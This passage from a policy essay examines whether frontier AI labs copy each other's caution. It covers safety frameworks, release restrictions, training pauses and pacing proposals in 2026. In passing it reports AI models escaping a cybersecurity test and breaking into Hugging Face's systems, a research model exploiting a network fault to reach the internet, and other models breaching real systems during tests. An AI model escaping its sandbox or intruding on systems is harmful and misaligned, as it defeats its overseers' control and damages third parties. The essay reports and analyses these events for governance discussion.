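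Gan finds that companies would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, provided they all published their capability research immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own work. But this would also help attackers and foreign developers, and would shorten the head start that makes restricted access useful. Fudenberg and Koh's evaluators might avoid this problem, since rivals need to know how fast a company is moving but don't need its methods.

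The companies in all three models also know more than real ones do. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can see where the safety threshold is. Real companies disagree about which AI models are dangerous, so a leader that sees a rival speed up can't tell whether the rival has broken an understanding or thinks its model is safe. In both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's, the companies are also equally fast and have no outside competitors. In practice, a leader might persuade OpenAI or Google to wait and still face a Chinese developer a few months behind.

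The models probably overestimate how much a company loses by waiting, because it can still sell limited access to a model it holds back or use it internally. Anthropic charged selected customers for Mythos Preview, and its engineers used Fable 5.2 for their own work before its release. A company may also keep developing at full speed while it restricts a release, so rivals can't take the restriction as proof that it has slowed down.

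Developers also have more options than the theoretical models include, such as a general release with safety filters. If the filters work, a leader has to hold the model back only until they are ready, and it can restrict the riskiest capabilities for longer while selling access to the rest.

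## Do rivals copy a leader's caution or take advantage of it?

Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model often hold back only if they expect their rivals to do the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have put similar conditions into their published safety policies. Since August 2026, these three companies and Meta have each limited, delayed or cancelled a model. They have copied some of each other's methods, such as separate access for security professionals, but have mostly kept releasing models while a competitor waited.

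### What the safety frameworks allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards at two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level makes existing kinds of severe harm much more likely, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could cause a new kind of severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own required safeguards in response. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

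The promise to stay more protective means little if the rival's model has open weights. Anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model, so almost any filter on OpenAI's model would be stronger. OpenAI would then have to judge the overall risk for itself, and the more harm people can already do with the open-weight model, the less OpenAI's model would add. OpenAI may have to make that judgement soon, since GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits.

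A rival's release can also influence OpenAI less visibly. When OpenAI's safety advisers assess whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk from other companies' models. The advisers only make recommendations; OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may redact it, so outsiders might never learn how much a competitor's model mattered.

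*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's earlier policy listed the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause development if it couldn't meet them. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet. It had already warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

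Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

| What rivals are doing | What OpenAI may or must do | What Anthropic promises for a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
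| None will soon have a comparable model | Keep its normal safeguards | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Keep its normal safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | May lower its own, but must announce this and stay above the rival | No promise to delay |
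| A rival has a better safeguard that costs about the same | No specific promise | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The third row matters most because just one careless competitor with a nearly equal model would release Anthropic from both promises to delay. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in that case. It also admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

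Google DeepMind's condition is the vaguest. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that following its own protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones. The condition sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't require an announcement. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it revised the framework in September 2025 to sharpen its definitions of critical capabilities, and in April 2026 to add a new kind of capability level.

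None of the three policies would stop a company from releasing a model just because a rival had held one back. Anthropic's comes closest, but it would require strong evidence that every close competitor had its risks under control. Such evidence is hard to get. In OpenAI's 30 November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, complained that they were making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

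### Why OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level could find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, protected its weights better, and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

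Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra's test results and a July incident as reasons for slowing down. In that incident, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

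The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level. OpenAI stopped only some of its work and began rolling out Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. That may have complied with the framework, because the August finding was preliminary and OpenAI had introduced stronger controls by then. But it shows that there can be several ways to apply even a rule that sounds absolute.

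OpenAI reserved Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, Axios reported. This gave rivals a chance to offer the public what OpenAI withheld, but the other leading American developers don't seem to have done so. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, whose filters block similar cyber uses, two days before Astra came out. It released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September.

Google also restricted its next models at first. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with limited access, and four weeks later it gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity defenders before anyone else. By then, the leading American developers commonly gave defenders early access. The restriction on Carbon lasted only 13 days, so it can't have hurt Google much.

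Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He used the delay to suggest that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, since each company could decide for itself when to wait. The delay could just as well have had ordinary technical causes. A company behind the leaders also loses less by waiting than one about to overtake them.

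### What rivals did while OpenAI waited

OpenAI had another problem on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a fault in the network settings and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

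The table lists some of the models that rivals released or announced after each decision to hold back. A model's inclusion doesn't mean that the decision caused its release or announcement.

| Decision | Stated reason or purpose | What came next from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber capabilities, August and September | Test results and the Hugging Face incident | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
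| Meta delays a Muse model, reported in mid-September | Safety and security | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | It fell short of the company's safety standards | Gemini 4 Carbon, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google limits Carbon, 28 October to 10 November | Early access for cybersecurity defenders | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic delays its next model, 30 November | Better security and alignment | GPT-6.2 Cyber, for eligible customers |

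Google was the most active rival, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to slowing down. If that count is right, Google gained attention during the weeks when OpenAI had planned to have a new flagship on sale. The cancellation came too late to be the reason Google trained these models. Google might have brought some of the launches forward in response, but no public document shows this.

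Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about six weeks after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1, compared with 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but two intervals are too few to show that Anthropic hurried.

Anthropic loosened its filters while OpenAI was being cautious, but it may not have done so to win over customers. Fable 5's first filters had been deliberately strict, so Anthropic had reason to relax them anyway. It also strengthened its defences against distillation in the same release, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

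So rivals kept to their schedules, or close to them, while OpenAI waited. This doesn't show that they lowered their standards to take advantage of the delay. The clearest sign of that would be an announcement from OpenAI that it was relaxing its own safeguards because of a competitor. OpenAI's framework would require such an announcement, and the company doesn't appear to have made one.

### The argument about pacing

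In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to employees', and that companies and governments coordinate, including internationally. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the essay. ANI, the news agency that produced that report, reported in September that Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit such evaluators.

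On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic wanted to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as humans intend. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

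Anthropic's written policy does not seem to have required this slowdown, which came nine months after the company gave up its commitment to pause. The policy's promises to delay depend on a clear lead or on strong evidence about every close competitor, and Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The text of a safety policy is a poor predictor of what a company will do, since the company may be more or less cautious than the text requires.

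Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", and it would use up half of a three-month lead. It looks smaller compared with Anthropic's rate of progress. METR, which had examined the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks out of six months would still make about as much progress as it had made in nine months the year before, and Anthropic postponed only one stage of one model.

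Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after their stock market debut. One day's trading in a newly listed company proves little, and other news may have moved the price. Still, if investors reward a company for being careful, it loses less by delaying, and the delay is weaker evidence of how much the company cares about safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against leaving decisions about caution to companies. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Instead, he wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic's self-imposed wait is only 14 days. The legal wait would be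 four to six times as long, which gives a rough idea of how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its American competitors had to accept it too.

Amodei's essay may have affected when OpenAI published its post about keeping people in control, but probably not the idea behind it. The post came out a few hours after the essay, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the post's central idea on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). He wanted developers to agree on a measure of AI progress and on how much better their monitoring had to be before they passed each threshold. OpenAI had also promised proposals for pacing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part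 II*, a policy paper that was circulating in October.

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower numbers being better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They published the perplexity of OpenAI's models over time even though competitors could learn from the figures.

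Such a measure could solve part of the problem in Anthropic's policy, because each company would know when a rival had reached a threshold. Perplexity can't yet serve as that measure. Its value depends on which text a developer uses and how the developer divides that text into pieces, and Pachocki acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, and the company hasn't said who would enforce the limits.

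OpenAI has its own reason to want common rules. Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They don't give a figure, and a company asking for rules that would bind its competitors has an interest in making the harm sound large. But rivals did release several strong models that autumn, so the claim is plausible.

Opponents object more to who would be in charge of caution than to caution itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that Amodei had explained at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. He also argued that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers. Amodei's September essay had drawn similar criticism. The objection has some force because such rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't show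 that the danger is small.

Google's many releases in the autumn don't necessarily conflict with Hassabis's support for pacing. Amodei was mainly asking companies to slow the development of future models, and Google was releasing models it had already trained. A better test of his support would be whether Google delays a training run, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

### Open models and Beijing's own limits

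Chinese developers have generally presented open access as the alternative to American restrictions, as Jie Tang of Z.ai did when Fable 5 went offline. They argue that everyone should benefit from AI and that customers shouldn't depend on a foreign government's permission. Open access also suits companies that are behind, because they give away less by publishing their weights than the leader would, and they gain users who might otherwise never try their models.

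This case for openness could weaken as Chinese models improve, because governments tend to protect technology they consider strategically valuable, and a model close to the frontier is more valuable than one a year behind. Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access in the summer. If it adopted them, China would be restricting its best models, as Anthropic did, but for different reasons.

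Until then, Chinese open-weight models limit how long American developers can wait. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. A six-week delay would leave most of that lead intact, but several in a row might not.

### Imitation or common causes?

One explanation for the restrictions since August is that Anthropic set a norm with Claude Mythos Preview and others followed. The best evidence of imitation is in the companies' procedures. OpenAI states in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it took some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track from Meta. Altman publicly promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. When Google gave Carbon to defenders first, it already knew the approach well because it had used Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner.

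These companies could copy such measures at little expense. A report takes staff time, and two weeks of early access for defenders delays revenue only slightly. Anthropic's policy also treats safeguards and delays differently, committing the company to a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard but not necessarily to a delay. It is also hard to establish who copied whom, because OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

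The other explanation is that the companies ran into similar problems at about the same time. This better explains when OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI limited Astra after its own tests and the Hugging Face incident, stopped training after a model got onto the internet, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when it failed internal testing. These events are enough to explain its decisions without any influence from a competitor. Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic's models had also breached real systems during tests. Pachocki told Axios that the industry needed to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, which suggests he expected others to face the same risks.

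Government pressure was another shared cause of caution. After the government intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June, any American developer whose model had strong cyber capabilities had reason to restrict it before the government did. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies test Astra before its release.

The second explanation fits Anthropic's November delay least well, because the company said no incident had caused it. OpenAI's pause in September might have made it easier for Anthropic to wait, by showing that a close competitor would also slow down. But Anthropic had described its models' breaches of real systems only months before, so it may have been responding to a growing risk rather than a particular incident. It had also moved more than 100 extra employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, which suggests that it had more work than it could finish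 by November.

Shared hazards therefore seem to explain most of the decisions to slow down, while imitation helps explain the form the restrictions took. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if a developer with clean test results, no recent incidents and no government request postponed a finished model because a rival had postponed one. None of the delays since August clearly fits that description. Meta's might, but Zuckerberg presented it as the company's own decision.
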